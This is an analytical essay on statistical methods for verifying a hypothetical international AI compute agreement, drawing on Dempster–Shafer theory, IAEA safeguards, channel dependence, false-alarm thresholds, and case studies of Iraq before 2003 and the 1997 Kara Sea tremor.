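Bayes' rule requires a prior, and sometimes nobody has a good basis for one. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer formalised in 1976, lets an analyst state a degree of ignorance instead of inventing a prior. *Uncertainty in Ontologies* (2011) counts this among the theory's major advantages over ordinary probability.

The analyst starts with a frame of discernment, a list of possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case. Here, the state either violates the agreement or complies with it. For each source of evidence, the analyst can then divide a total weight of 1, called mass, among "violates", "complies", and the two together, which means "don't know".

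Suppose satellite images assign a mass of 0.4 to "violates" and 0.6 to "don't know", while an insider's report assigns 0.5 to each. Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigning the product to what the two conclusions have in common. "Don't know" gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because it requires both sources to be undecided, and "violates" gets the remaining 0.7. When all the evidence points the same way, this is the same calculation as the formula for the probability that at least one of several channels detects a violation.

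Now suppose an inspection turns up nothing, and the analyst puts 0.6 on "complies" and 0.4 on "don't know". The products are as follows.

| | Inspection: complies (0.6) | Inspection: don't know (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier evidence: violates (0.7) | Contradiction, 0.42 | Violates, 0.28 |
| Earlier evidence: don't know (0.3) | Complies, 0.18 | Don't know, 0.12 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.42 and scales up the rest so that it adds to 1 again. "Violates" ends up with 0.48, "complies" with 0.31 and "don't know" with 0.21. Support for a violation is therefore at least 0.48, and would be 0.69 if all the "don't know" mass went to "violates".

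Discarding contradictions gives counterintuitive results when sources disagree sharply. Suppose one analyst is 99 percent sure that a heat source is a hidden data center, another is 99 percent sure that it is a power station, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to a smelter. The rule discards everything except the smelter, which both analysts thought very unlikely, and assigns it a mass of 1. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes that such results have prompted a large body of research on how to handle conflict.

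Conflict also affects how the output can be interpreted. In *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, Brodzik and Enders (2011) work through a case with some conflict in which Dempster's rule gives different values from the ordinary laws of probability. They see this as support for not interpreting the theory's results as probabilities in general. The 0.48 above therefore cannot replace the posterior probability when calculating whether to act.

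In treaty monitoring, it is used mostly for design. Newton, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied a version called the theory of hints to variations on a simple hypothetical treaty inspection to determine which arrangement was preferable. Newton wanted a method that gives designers numbers to work with even when there is little data on how new technologies perform. Designers of an AI agreement would also have little such data.

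### The IAEA's state-level approach

Every year the IAEA has to reach conclusions about whole countries from mixed evidence. For decades it applied much the same checks to facilities of the same type wherever they were. After the Additional Protocol gave it access to more information in the late 1990s, it began to develop state-level approaches, which are safeguards plans for individual countries.

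The plan starts from how that country could obtain material for a bomb, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. Analysts work out which routes are technically plausible and how quickly each could succeed, then choose inspections and other measures to cover them. A state evaluation group then compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific publications, trade data and other sources. When these disagree, the agency can ask for an explanation or request access to a site.

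The evaluators also have a reference work called the Physical Model, which describes each process that can lead to weapons material and the signs it would leave, such as special equipment or traces in the environment. Each sign is rated weak, medium or strong according to how specific it is to that process. The ratings serve a similar purpose to likelihood ratios, since a strong sign rarely appears for any other reason, but they do not require the agency to assign a number.

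The amount of evidence also makes a number hard to produce. Kabak and Ruan (2010) report in *A cumulative belief degree-based approach for missing values in nuclear safeguards evaluation* that IAEA experts judge more than 900 indicators, and that the results are usually incomplete because there are so many indicators, expertise is lacking or sources are unavailable. They propose a way to combine the judgments despite the gaps. *An evidential evaluation of nuclear safeguards* (2019) uses Dempster–Shafer theory for the same purpose, assigning a missing judgment to a set of several possible values.

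The agency publishes its findings in words. For a state with an Additional Protocol, the strongest finding is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is easier for 180 governments to accept than a probability, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the evaluators were 80 or 99 percent sure.

An AI agreement could copy the procedure without most of the nuclear content. Its evaluators would list the routes open to a particular state, such as misusing a declared site or leaving existing chips off the opening register, and assign channels to each. A state with its own chip factories would need a different mix of channels from one that imports every chip. The evaluators would have nothing like the Physical Model, which draws on long experience of how nuclear programs work.

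### Where the likelihood ratios would come from

Small errors in the ratios compound. If all four ratios in the earlier example were half as large, the final probability would be 27 percent instead of 86 percent. If all four were twice as large, it would be 99 percent. No AI agreement exists, so the ratios cannot come from a record of past violations.

Analysts could still begin now to measure the denominator of each ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence when there is no violation. They could count how many factories look like data centers in infrared images, or how often the shipping records of law-abiding firms fail to match. The numerator, the chance of seeing the evidence when a state is hiding a cluster, is harder to measure.

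Analysts can ask experts for an estimate, but the question has to be how likely the heat would be if there were a hidden cluster. If they are asked how likely a cluster is, given the heat, experts will mix in their own prior, and an analyst who then applies Bayes' rule will count that prior twice. *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement* points out that Bayesian networks can combine expert judgment with historical data, which may matter because the factors behind a state's decision to seek nuclear weapons change over time. Coles and colleagues could check their experts against six decades of nuclear history, but there would be no comparable record for checking experts on hidden AI clusters.

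Exercises could provide some of the missing data. Wasil and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which one group tries to evade a verification regime so that its designers can strengthen it, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs. In arms control, the UK–Norway Initiative rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead. For AI, a cloud company might leave some real clusters off a practice register while a second team, without being told how many, tried to find them. Dividing the team's detection rate by its false-alarm rate would give an estimate of the likelihood ratio for a positive finding. The exercise would probably overstate the verifier's abilities, because the company wouldn't control the police or the power grid, as a cheating government might, and the searchers would know that something might be hidden.

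The remaining source is analogy, and the closest analogy to chip accounting is chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted to China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public evidence therefore covers about 45 percent of the smuggled computing power at the median estimate, and from a fifth to nearly all of it across the range.

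The 45 percent figure is a poor substitute for the invented 20 percent detection probability for chip accounting. It is the share of chips that left a public trace over several years, and the total number of chips is itself an estimate. The chips also passed through dealers who were breaking another country's export law. A government that kept part of its own stock off a register would need fewer middlemen and could punish anyone who talked.

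## When the channels are not independent

If the five channels in the invented case are independent, together they have a 59 percent chance of catching the hidden cluster within a year. Nobody could be sure in advance that they are independent. The chance could be much lower if the channels tend to fail together, and higher if some tend to succeed when others fail.

### What independence requires

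Two channels are independent if someone who already knows whether the state is cheating would learn nothing about one channel from the other's result. For a violation V and alarms A and B, this means

P(A and B | V) = P(A | V) × P(B | V)

where the vertical bar stands for "given". The same equation has to hold when there is no violation.

Two good channels will often raise alarms about the same states, because cheating sets off both. Independence fails only if their alarms are also correlated among cheaters alone or among honest states alone. This can happen when some cheaters are better at hiding than others. A cheater that the satellites miss is more likely to be a skilled one, so the intelligence services are more likely to miss it too, even if the two channels never share information.

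With more than two channels, full independence requires the miss probabilities to multiply for every combination of channels. Three channels that each miss half the time can be independent in pairs and still all miss together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth that full independence implies.

### How much dependence could matter

Even a verifier who knows nothing about the dependence can put limits on the combined probability. If channel i has a probability pᵢ of raising an alarm, then

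largest pᵢ ≤ chance of at least one alarm ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

with an upper limit of 100 percent if the sum is larger. Several channels together can't do worse than the best of them. They do no better if the others only ever catch projects that the best one catches anyway, and they reach the sum if no two channels ever catch the same project.

In the invented case, the yearly chance of detection therefore lies between 25 percent, the chance from intelligence alone, and 80 percent. Over two years, it lies between 25 and 100 percent, compared with 83 percent if the channels are independent.

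The table shows the effect for two of the channels, chip accounting (20 percent a year) and intelligence (25 percent). Each percentage point of overlap lowers the combined detection probability by one percentage point.

| Relation between the two channels | Both raise an alarm | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| They never catch the same project | 0% | 45% |
| Independent | 5% | 40% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 10% | 35% |
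| Accounting catches only what intelligence catches | 20% | 25% |

Six layers that each catch a violation half the time reach the 98 percent worked out earlier only if they are independent. Otherwise the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers on people and three on technology. If the three human layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the six would catch 75 percent of violations, the same as two independent layers.

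Dependence also makes a year without alarms less reassuring. If the channels overlap completely, in both their detections and their false alarms, such a year lowers suspicion from 5 percent to only 3.9 percent, compared with the 2.35 percent calculated for independent channels.

### One concealment effort that defeats everything

The limits above describe the worst case of dependence between channels. Channels can become dependent through a common cause, for example, which is a single event or act of concealment that makes several of them fail together.

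Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a single concealment effort permanently defeats every channel. The probability of detection can then never exceed 70 percent. To keep the comparison fair, each channel's average chance of detection in the first year stays the same, so its chance must be higher when the concealment fails. Intelligence, for example, has an average chance of 25 percent, so it must catch the cluster in about 36 percent of those cases (0.25 / 0.7).

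| Years of monitoring | Detected, if channels are independent | Detected, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 51% |
| 2 | 83% | 65% |
| 3 | 93% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

After one year the difference is small enough to overlook, but it grows because the easy cases are detected early and the hard ones remain. If the cluster exists and two years have passed without an alarm, the probability that its concealment defeats every channel has risen from 30 to 86 percent. A third year of the same monitoring then has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting it.

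Doubling the number of channels raises the probability of detection within two years from 65 to 70 percent, if the new channels are as good as the old and exposed to the same common cause. Cutting the chance of total concealment from 30 to 10 percent instead, with the original channels otherwise working as before, raises it from 65 to 84 percent. A verifier with money for one improvement should therefore ask what could hide a violation from all its channels at once before buying another channel of the same kind.

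### Counting one fact twice

Dependence also distorts the interpretation of evidence already collected, such as the four findings that raised an analyst's suspicion from 1 to 86 percent in the earlier example.

Suppose the unexplained heat and the unexplained power draw always appear together. Once the analyst has counted one reading, the other has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it was certain to follow whether or not the state was cheating. If the analyst keeps the stronger ratio, 4 for the power draw, and multiplies it by 5 for the missing chips and 10 for the insider's report, the odds of cheating are 200 to 99, a probability of 67 percent. The Bayesian network in the previous section gave 71 percent because there the two readings overlapped only partly.

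The correct rule is to ask how much more probable each new finding is under a violation, given everything already found:

ratio for B after A = P(B | A, violation) / P(B | A, no violation)

Repeated reports from a single source are the extreme case of dependence. Suppose one informant sends 100 reports, and an analyst treats each as weak, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The ratios multiply to nearly 14,000, enough to raise a 1 percent suspicion to more than 99 percent. But an informant who is making the story up is as likely to send the hundredth report as the first, so all 100 together are no stronger evidence than one person's word.

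### Where dependence would come from in an AI agreement

The most obvious source of dependence is shared data. Chip accounting would cover many of the same sales as intelligence services' analysis of trade and payments. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing chips by combining supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Several of these methods would rely on information from the same suppliers. If the suppliers' records omit 200,000 H100e, accounting and trade analysis will both miss them, but power monitoring could still find the cluster that uses them.

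Technical layers can also share equipment. Baker and colleagues' network taps and analog sensors observe different things, but both would probably need trusted clusters, which are small sets of mutually secured computers where the parties analyse the data. A flaw in those computers could disable both layers.

Whistleblowers, staff who answer inspectors' questions and agents recruited by foreign services all live under the same security service. If it frightens employees into silence, it weakens all three channels at once. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might block employees from contacting the verifier. Some ability to detect violations would remain, because intelligence services also intercept messages and break into networks.

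Analysts can be a common cause too. If the same team reads the satellite images, the trade data and the informants' reports, one mistaken assumption can bias its reading of all three.

Finally, a cheater chooses where to hide. Suppose a state has two possible sites, and satellites and intelligence would each have a 40 percent chance of detecting a project at the first and a 10 percent chance at the second. Each channel averages 25 percent across the two sites, so treating the channels as independent suggests a 44 percent chance that at least one detects the project. But the state will pick the second site, where that chance is 19 percent. Tests that average over many kinds of project will therefore overstate the chance of catching a state that has studied its options.

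### When one channel guides another

Some dependence helps the verifier. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. When inspectors use an image to decide where to go, the two channels become strongly dependent, and inspections become far more useful.

In the invented case, the other four channels have a 54 percent chance of giving inspectors a lead within a year. If inspectors who follow a lead find the cluster half the time, their overall chance of finding it rises from 10 to about 32 percent.

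The chance that anything raises an alarm is still 59 percent, because inspectors who follow a lead are responding to an earlier alarm. Their inspections turn suspicion into proof. Multiplying in the 32 percent as if inspections were independent would give a detection probability of 69 percent, which is ten points too high.

Guidance can also raise the chance of a first alarm if a hint too weak to justify one is still enough to point a satellite at the right place. The verifier then has to remember why it looked there, which American analysts failed to do in the case of Iraq.

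### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no biological stockpiles, no credible signs of renewed chemical production and no attempt since 1991 to rebuild a nuclear capability.

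The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concludes in its opening letter that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Its case study of Iraq contains nearly every form of dependence described above. The agencies made a false accusation rather than missing a violation, but evidence that only appears independent can lead to either error.

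Repeated reports from one source had the largest effect on the biological estimate. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons plants from a single Iraqi, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused the Americans direct access. The CIA decided in 2004 that he had made the story up, probably to gain permanent asylum.

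Three other people had each supplied one report about mobile facilities, and analysts took these as confirmation. One of the three later withdrew his account. Another was a known fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned about him in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources without making clear that nearly all the reporting came from one man.

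Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the United Nations Security Council that Curveball's account "has been corroborated by other sources" (quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*). According to the National Security Archive, both major official U.S. investigations traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball.

Imagery confirmed that buildings Curveball had described existed, but a CIA officer who doubted him objected that this proved only that he had been there. A liar who has visited a site can describe it as well as an honest witness, so an accurate description has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of honesty. Another CIA official heard that Curveball might be a fabricator but thought it unimportant because he assumed the agencies had other streams of reporting.

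Agencies also relied on each other's mistakes. CIA analysts were confident that Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, partly because the government's rocket specialists had judged the tubes too precisely made for rockets. The specialists later admitted that they had not known how precise the relevant Iraqi rockets had to be. The two agencies agreed, but only the specialists' agency had made the technical judgment. Similarly, the CIA recalled three reports of a uranium deal with Niger after concluding that the reporting came from forged documents.

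The chemical estimate depended mainly on satellite images of a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi depots. Analysts reasoned that the trucks were carrying chemical munitions, that there were enough trucks to show the army already had such weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. The Silberman-Robb Commission calls this "layering", because each judgment rested on the one before and analysts did not carry the uncertainty forward. For example, if they had been 80 percent sure of each of the three steps, they should have been only about 51 percent sure of the conclusion. After the war, image analysts reviewed one of the most suspicious sites and saw ordinary maintenance and supply work.

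Even the apparent increase in truck traffic may have been partly a result of more frequent American satellite imaging. The United States more than doubled its imagery of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002 and expanded coverage in March 2002, just when activity seemed to rise. Many analysts did not know that coverage had increased. They also had no earlier level of traffic to compare with at depots that satellites had rarely photographed before.

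Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a program, but Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that a state hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. One unreliable informant therefore raised confidence in two of the estimate's main conclusions.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies shared a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active weapons program, which led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive (CNN transcript, 2004). The presumption was understandable, since the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. But once analysts held it, almost no evidence could count against it. When images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive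 the satellites.

Under Bayes' rule, a finding and its opposite cannot both confirm the same theory. If a clear route would have raised the probability of a violation, a blocked route must lower it, though an analyst may lower it only a little because deception is possible.

Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because at least one of them was receiving Curveball's reports too. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise overestimate the evidence for a hidden cluster if several governments announced that their own intelligence confirmed it when all of them had heard about it from the same informant.

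### The case for relying on layers anyway

Baker and colleagues claim only that their layers are "largely" independent, which is reasonable because chips' own activity logs, power meters and employee reports fail for different reasons. For example, forging a chip's log doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Each layer is meant to be sufficient on its own when fully built, so only one would need to keep working.

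Adding a channel can never lower the chance of at least one detection, though the gain may not justify the expense. Dependence between channels may also sometimes favor the verifier. To hide from one channel, a state may have to expose itself to another, for example by hiring more contractors, who may talk, or by making purchases that leave a trail. If so, a project that escapes the satellites is more likely to be exposed by an informant, and the true chance of at least one detection is higher than it would be if the channels were independent.

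The strength of this reply depends on which layers exist. Until the technical layers are finished, a verifier would rely mostly on the human ones. These are the most likely to fail together because they are the most exposed to a single security service.

A cautious verifier could assume complete overlap between channels that share an opponent and independence between groups. In the invented case, the verifier would count inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers as one channel with a 25 percent chance of detection, alongside chip accounting and remote sensing. The yearly detection probability is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 49 percent. This figure seems easier to defend than 59 percent, although a common cause affecting all the groups would lower it further.

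### Making the channels more independent

The Silberman-Robb Commission's remedies deal mainly with shared sources and shared assumptions. The Commission wanted agencies that discover a fabricator to recall or reissue all his reports with a warning attached, so that analysts would not have to remember which ones came from him. It also noted that the agencies could not electronically trace which sources each finished assessment relied on. An AI verification body could record these links from the start and count sources rather than reports when it describes the strength of its evidence.

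To counter shared assumptions, the commission recommended competing analysis by different agencies and groups "licensed to be troublesome". It insisted that such groups also argue for less alarming explanations, because earlier groups had taken only a harder line. Some agencies dissented over Iraq and came somewhat closer to the truth than the majority. The commission still thought formal dissent was not enough, because analysts also have to test each piece of evidence against other explanations as they work.

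The MIRI draft would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Two rival governments are unlikely to share assumptions about a third country, so a conclusion they both reach is more informative than one reached by two allies. This holds only if each government collects its own evidence, because otherwise both would be relying on the same source.

The drawback of separating channels is that they can't guide each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American agencies for failing to share information. The Silberman-Robb Commission observed that Iraq was a different problem, because most analysts already agreed. It also credited the agencies' successes elsewhere largely to "innovative and multi-agency collection techniques". A verifier can get some of the benefits of both separation and sharing if its teams share leads, always with their origin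 attached, but keep their conclusions to themselves until each has reached one. It should also photograph a fixed set of ordinary sites on a regular schedule, so that it has a baseline for judging later increases in activity.

Channels that depend on people should give insiders a route that the local security service does not control. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between inspectors and employees, perhaps as structured interviews. An employee who attends a compulsory meeting attracts less suspicion than one who asks for a meeting. The state could still coach or threaten staff beforehand, so interviews would reduce the dependence but not remove it.

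Exercises could measure how much dependence remains if the team playing the cheater tries to defeat all the channels at once. Suppose accounting misses 80 percent of practice clusters and intelligence misses 75 percent. If the channels were independent, 60 percent of the clusters would escape both. If 72 percent escape both, the channels share a weakness. However, telling 60 percent from 72 percent by the usual statistical standards would take more than 100 exercises, and few governments would run that many. Reviewing why both channels missed in each joint failure would cost less and could reveal a common cause after a handful of exercises.

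## False alarms and the choice of an alarm threshold

A verifier can also wrongly suspect a state that has kept the agreement. The false-alarm probability is the chance that this happens within a stated time. A verifier who accused every state every year would have a detection probability of 100 percent, so a detection probability means little without its false-alarm probability.

### The trade-off between the two errors

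The alarm threshold is the amount of evidence at which a verifier acts. A higher threshold prevents false alarms but lets more violations through.

For example, suppose the verifier in the invented case uses sales records to estimate how many chips a state owns and compares the total with the state's register. The records contain errors, so even an honest state will usually show some gap. Assume the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 165,000 H100e, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 165,000 of the truth. If a state hides 200,000 H100e, the estimated gap follows the same curve, centered on 200,000 instead of zero.

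| Estimated gap that raises an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 H100e | 20% | 64% |
| 211,000 H100e | 10% | 47% |
| 271,000 H100e | 5% | 33% |
| 339,000 H100e | 2% | 20% |
| 384,000 H100e | 1% | 13% |

The 2 percent row matches the figures for chip accounting in the earlier sections. Plotting the last column against the middle one gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the verifier along this curve, so the verifier needs better evidence to reduce both false alarms and missed detections. If it halved the errors in its records, for example, it could keep false alarms at 2 percent and raise its chance of catching the cluster from 20 to 64 percent.

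### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have faced this trade-off for decades. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of uranium or plutonium in a plant's books and the amount measured. It is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. The IAEA traditionally treats a MUF as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. An honest plant would exceed the two-standard-deviation limit in about one of every 22 material balances, and the three-standard-deviation limit in about one of every 370. The agency generally sets the false-alarm probability at a small value, such as 1 percent, to limit how many discrepancies its inspectors have to investigate.

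At a large plant, inspectors who keep the false-alarm rate low can reliably detect only very large losses. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) discusses an estimate for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, where the measurement error was about 1 percent of the plutonium passing through in a year. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and a 95 percent chance of detection requires a true loss another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was therefore 3.29 standard deviations, or 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 times the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. By the same formula, the smallest gap that the chip accounting above could reliably detect is about 543,000 H100e.

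Lyman also describes several discrepancies that took years to resolve.

| Plant | Plutonium discrepancy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication plant, Tokai, Japan | About 69 kg by 1994 | The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and reported less than 10 kg in November 1996 |
| Reprocessing plant, Tokai, Japan | 206 kg, announced in January 2003 | Japan later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay |
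| Cadarache, France | An "unacceptable amount", reported in 2002 | European inspectors had accepted the operator's explanation by September 2004 |
| Sellafield, United Kingdom | 29.6 kg, published in February 2005 | The operator said the figure did not mean that any material had left its plants |

Lyman presents these as accounting failures and does not claim that anyone diverted the plutonium. At the Tokai fuel plant, for example, plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment. The IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing, so it wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes and recover the powder. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public.

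A discrepancy can also be real. In March 2005, accounting staff at Sellafield noticed a shortfall at the site's Thorp plant. A pipe had been leaking for about eight months, and the spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airports do, because losing even one bomb's worth of material could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable argument about how to weigh false alarms against missed losses, but at Tokai the inspectors already had an alarm and lacked a quick way to resolve it. Without one, a lower threshold would mostly have added to the backlog of unresolved alarms.

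### How often an alarm means cheating

If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false even when each channel seldom makes a mistake, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that, in the invented case, each of the same five independent channels has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, and 5 percent of states are hiding a cluster like the one described.

Out of 1,000 yearly reviews of a state, 50 would then involve a cheater and 950 an honest state. At least one channel raises an alarm in 59 percent of the cheating cases, or about 29 reviews, and in 9.6 percent of the honest cases (1 − 0.98⁵), or about 91 reviews. Only 29 of the 120 reviews with an alarm (24 percent) involve a cheater.

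The verifier could wait until two or more channels had raised an alarm.

| Channels that must raise an alarm within a year | Cheaters caught | Honest states wrongly suspected | Chance that a suspected state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 9.6% | 24% |
| Two | 18% | 0.38% | 71% |
| Three | 3% | 0.008% | 95% |

Requiring two alarms makes suspicion much more reliable but misses more than two-thirds of the cheaters that the one-alarm rule would catch. Carrying alarms over from one year to the next avoids part of this loss. Over the two years of the invented case, it raises the share of cheaters caught by the two-alarm rule from 33 to 49 percent and the share of honest states wrongly suspected from 0.8 to 1.6 percent.

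The 71 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms in different channels are independent. Suppose that half of the false alarms from remote sensing coincide with false alarms from intelligence, perhaps because both detect the same unlisted factory. Two or more channels would then raise a false alarm in 1.2 percent of honest cases instead of 0.38 percent, and the chance that a suspected state is cheating would fall from 71 to 44 percent.

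The probability that a state with alarms is cheating also depends on the assumed share of cheaters. If 1 percent of states cheat, that probability is only 6 percent after one or more alarms and 32 percent after two or more. If 20 percent cheat, it is already 60 percent after one or more alarms.

### Innocent explanations for AI alarms

Ordinary data centers would probably be the sites most often mistaken for a hidden AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. If analysts wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each year, they would have about five false alarms a year. The same paper estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a hidden cluster of 200,000 would draw about 260 megawatts, more than most ordinary data centers. But it also reports that the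 computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A cluster with the same computing power built from chips two years newer would need only about 100 megawatts and would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary site.

Like AI data centers, cryptocurrency mines fill large buildings with chips that run day and night, use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Most mining chips can do only the calculation that mining requires, so an inspector could identify them quickly inside the building, but not from satellite images or power records. Where mining is illegal, owners have a reason to hide their mines, so signs of concealment are weaker evidence of an AI violation than they may seem.

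Chip records would have gaps even without cheating, because chips fail, owners scrap or resell them, and companies go bankrupt. If a state owned 10 million H100e and its records were wrong by 2 percent, the gap would be 200,000 H100e, as large as the hidden cluster. The MIRI draft's rules on broken chips would prevent some later gaps, but they could not account for chips that disappeared before the agreement began.

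At declared sites, a permitted job may look like forbidden training. Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that monitors must first distinguish training from inference and from non-AI computing, such as weather forecasting or physics simulations. If software flagged one permitted job in 10,000 as forbidden training, a site that ran a million permitted jobs a year would produce 100 false alarms.

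### Setting the threshold from the costs

To choose a threshold, a verifier has to compare the harm from each error. Let L be the loss from leaving a violation alone, C the cost of accusing an honest state, and p the probability that the state is cheating. Accusing is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If a wrong accusation and a missed violation cause equal losses, the verifier should accuse when cheating is more likely than not. If a wrong accusation causes a tenth of the loss that a missed violation does, the verifier should accuse when the probability of cheating is above 9 percent. The formula assumes that an accusation prevents the whole loss from a violation. If it prevents only part, L is smaller and the threshold rises.

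The decision to accuse should be based on the probability of a violation given the alarms actually observed. The 24 percent in the previous table is an average over all cases with at least one alarm. If exactly one channel has raised an alarm, the probability is 19 percent, so accusing is worthwhile only if a wrong accusation is less than about 23 percent as bad as a missed violation. If exactly two channels have raised alarms, the probability is 68 percent, and accusing is worthwhile even if a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation.

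Governments will disagree about how harmful false alarms and missed violations are. A government that expects a covert AI project to be catastrophic will want to act on weak evidence, while one that mainly fears the collapse of the agreement will want to wait. Their judgments may also shift once they know whether the suspect is an ally or a rival, so the parties would do better to agree on thresholds before any alarm.

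### The alarm ladder

A single threshold forces a choice between doing nothing and making an accusation. However, asking a question costs far less than accusing a state, so the formula gives it a much lower threshold. A verifier can therefore use a ladder of responses:

1. **Query:** ask the state informally about the discrepancy.
2. **Clarification:** formally request records, measurements or a meeting.
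3. **Challenge inspection:** visit the suspected site.
4. **Accusation:** declare a violation to the other parties.

In the invented case, suppose honest states can explain 60 percent of false alarms in reply to a query and half of the rest during clarification. Cheaters manage to explain away 10 percent of alarms at the first step and 20 percent of the rest at the second. Suppose also that inspectors then find the cluster half the time if there is one, and wrongly believe they have found one in 1 percent of visits to honest states. The table shows the results for 1,000 yearly reviews of a state, using the figures from the base-rate example.

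| Stage | Cheaters still under suspicion | Honest states still under suspicion | Share that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any alarm | 29 | 91 | 24% |
| After the query | 26 | 37 | 42% |
| After clarification | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| After the inspection | 11 | 0.2 | 98% |

The ladder leads to an accusation against 21 percent of cheaters, compared with 18 percent under the two-alarm rule. It also leads to fewer wrong accusations (0.2 instead of 3.7), because each step adds new evidence. The two-alarm rule ignores any alarm that a second channel does not also raise.

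A ladder also has drawbacks. In this example, 18 honest states would have to accept a challenge inspection. A query also alerts a cheater that the verifier has noticed something, and perhaps which channel detected it, so the verifier may want to quietly collect more evidence before asking. A state could also prolong each step while its hidden project continued, so the agreement would need deadlines and a rule that missing one moves the case up a step.

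The IAEA has most of these steps. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* notes that the agency's anomalies and discrepancies "normally result from innocent causes". If a state's explanations and the findings of routine inspections are inadequate, the agency can consult the state and then carry out a special inspection, which may include places that inspectors don't normally visit.

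### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Russia's nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty less than a year earlier. Smith (1997) reports in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* that two days after the tremor, the CIA alerted senior American officials that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test, and Washington protested to Moscow. But the tremor had come from beneath the sea, about 130 km from the test site.

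The satellite and seismic evidence seemed to support the same conclusion but had separate causes. Satellites had photographed crews lowering test equipment into the ground at the site, where Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments that it said involved no nuclear fission. Some of the seismic signals resembled those of past explosions, but seismologists concluded that the tremor was an earthquake. Because both sources appeared to show a test, requiring two alarms would not have prevented the accusation.

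A further check would have helped, because computers at a prototype monitoring center in Virginia had already placed the tremor offshore within about an hour. The CIA's committee discounted readings from two stations and decided that the tremor was probably at sea but might have been at the test site. The alert then left out this doubt and, through an error that officials could not explain, gave the coordinates of an earlier nuclear test on the island.

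Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, gave several reasons to identify the event as an earthquake. The water there was about 400 meters deep, which made a secret test implausible without a large drilling operation. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes. A station in Finland also recorded pressure waves that were weak relative to the shear waves, a pattern typical of earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya and unlike that of nuclear explosions there.

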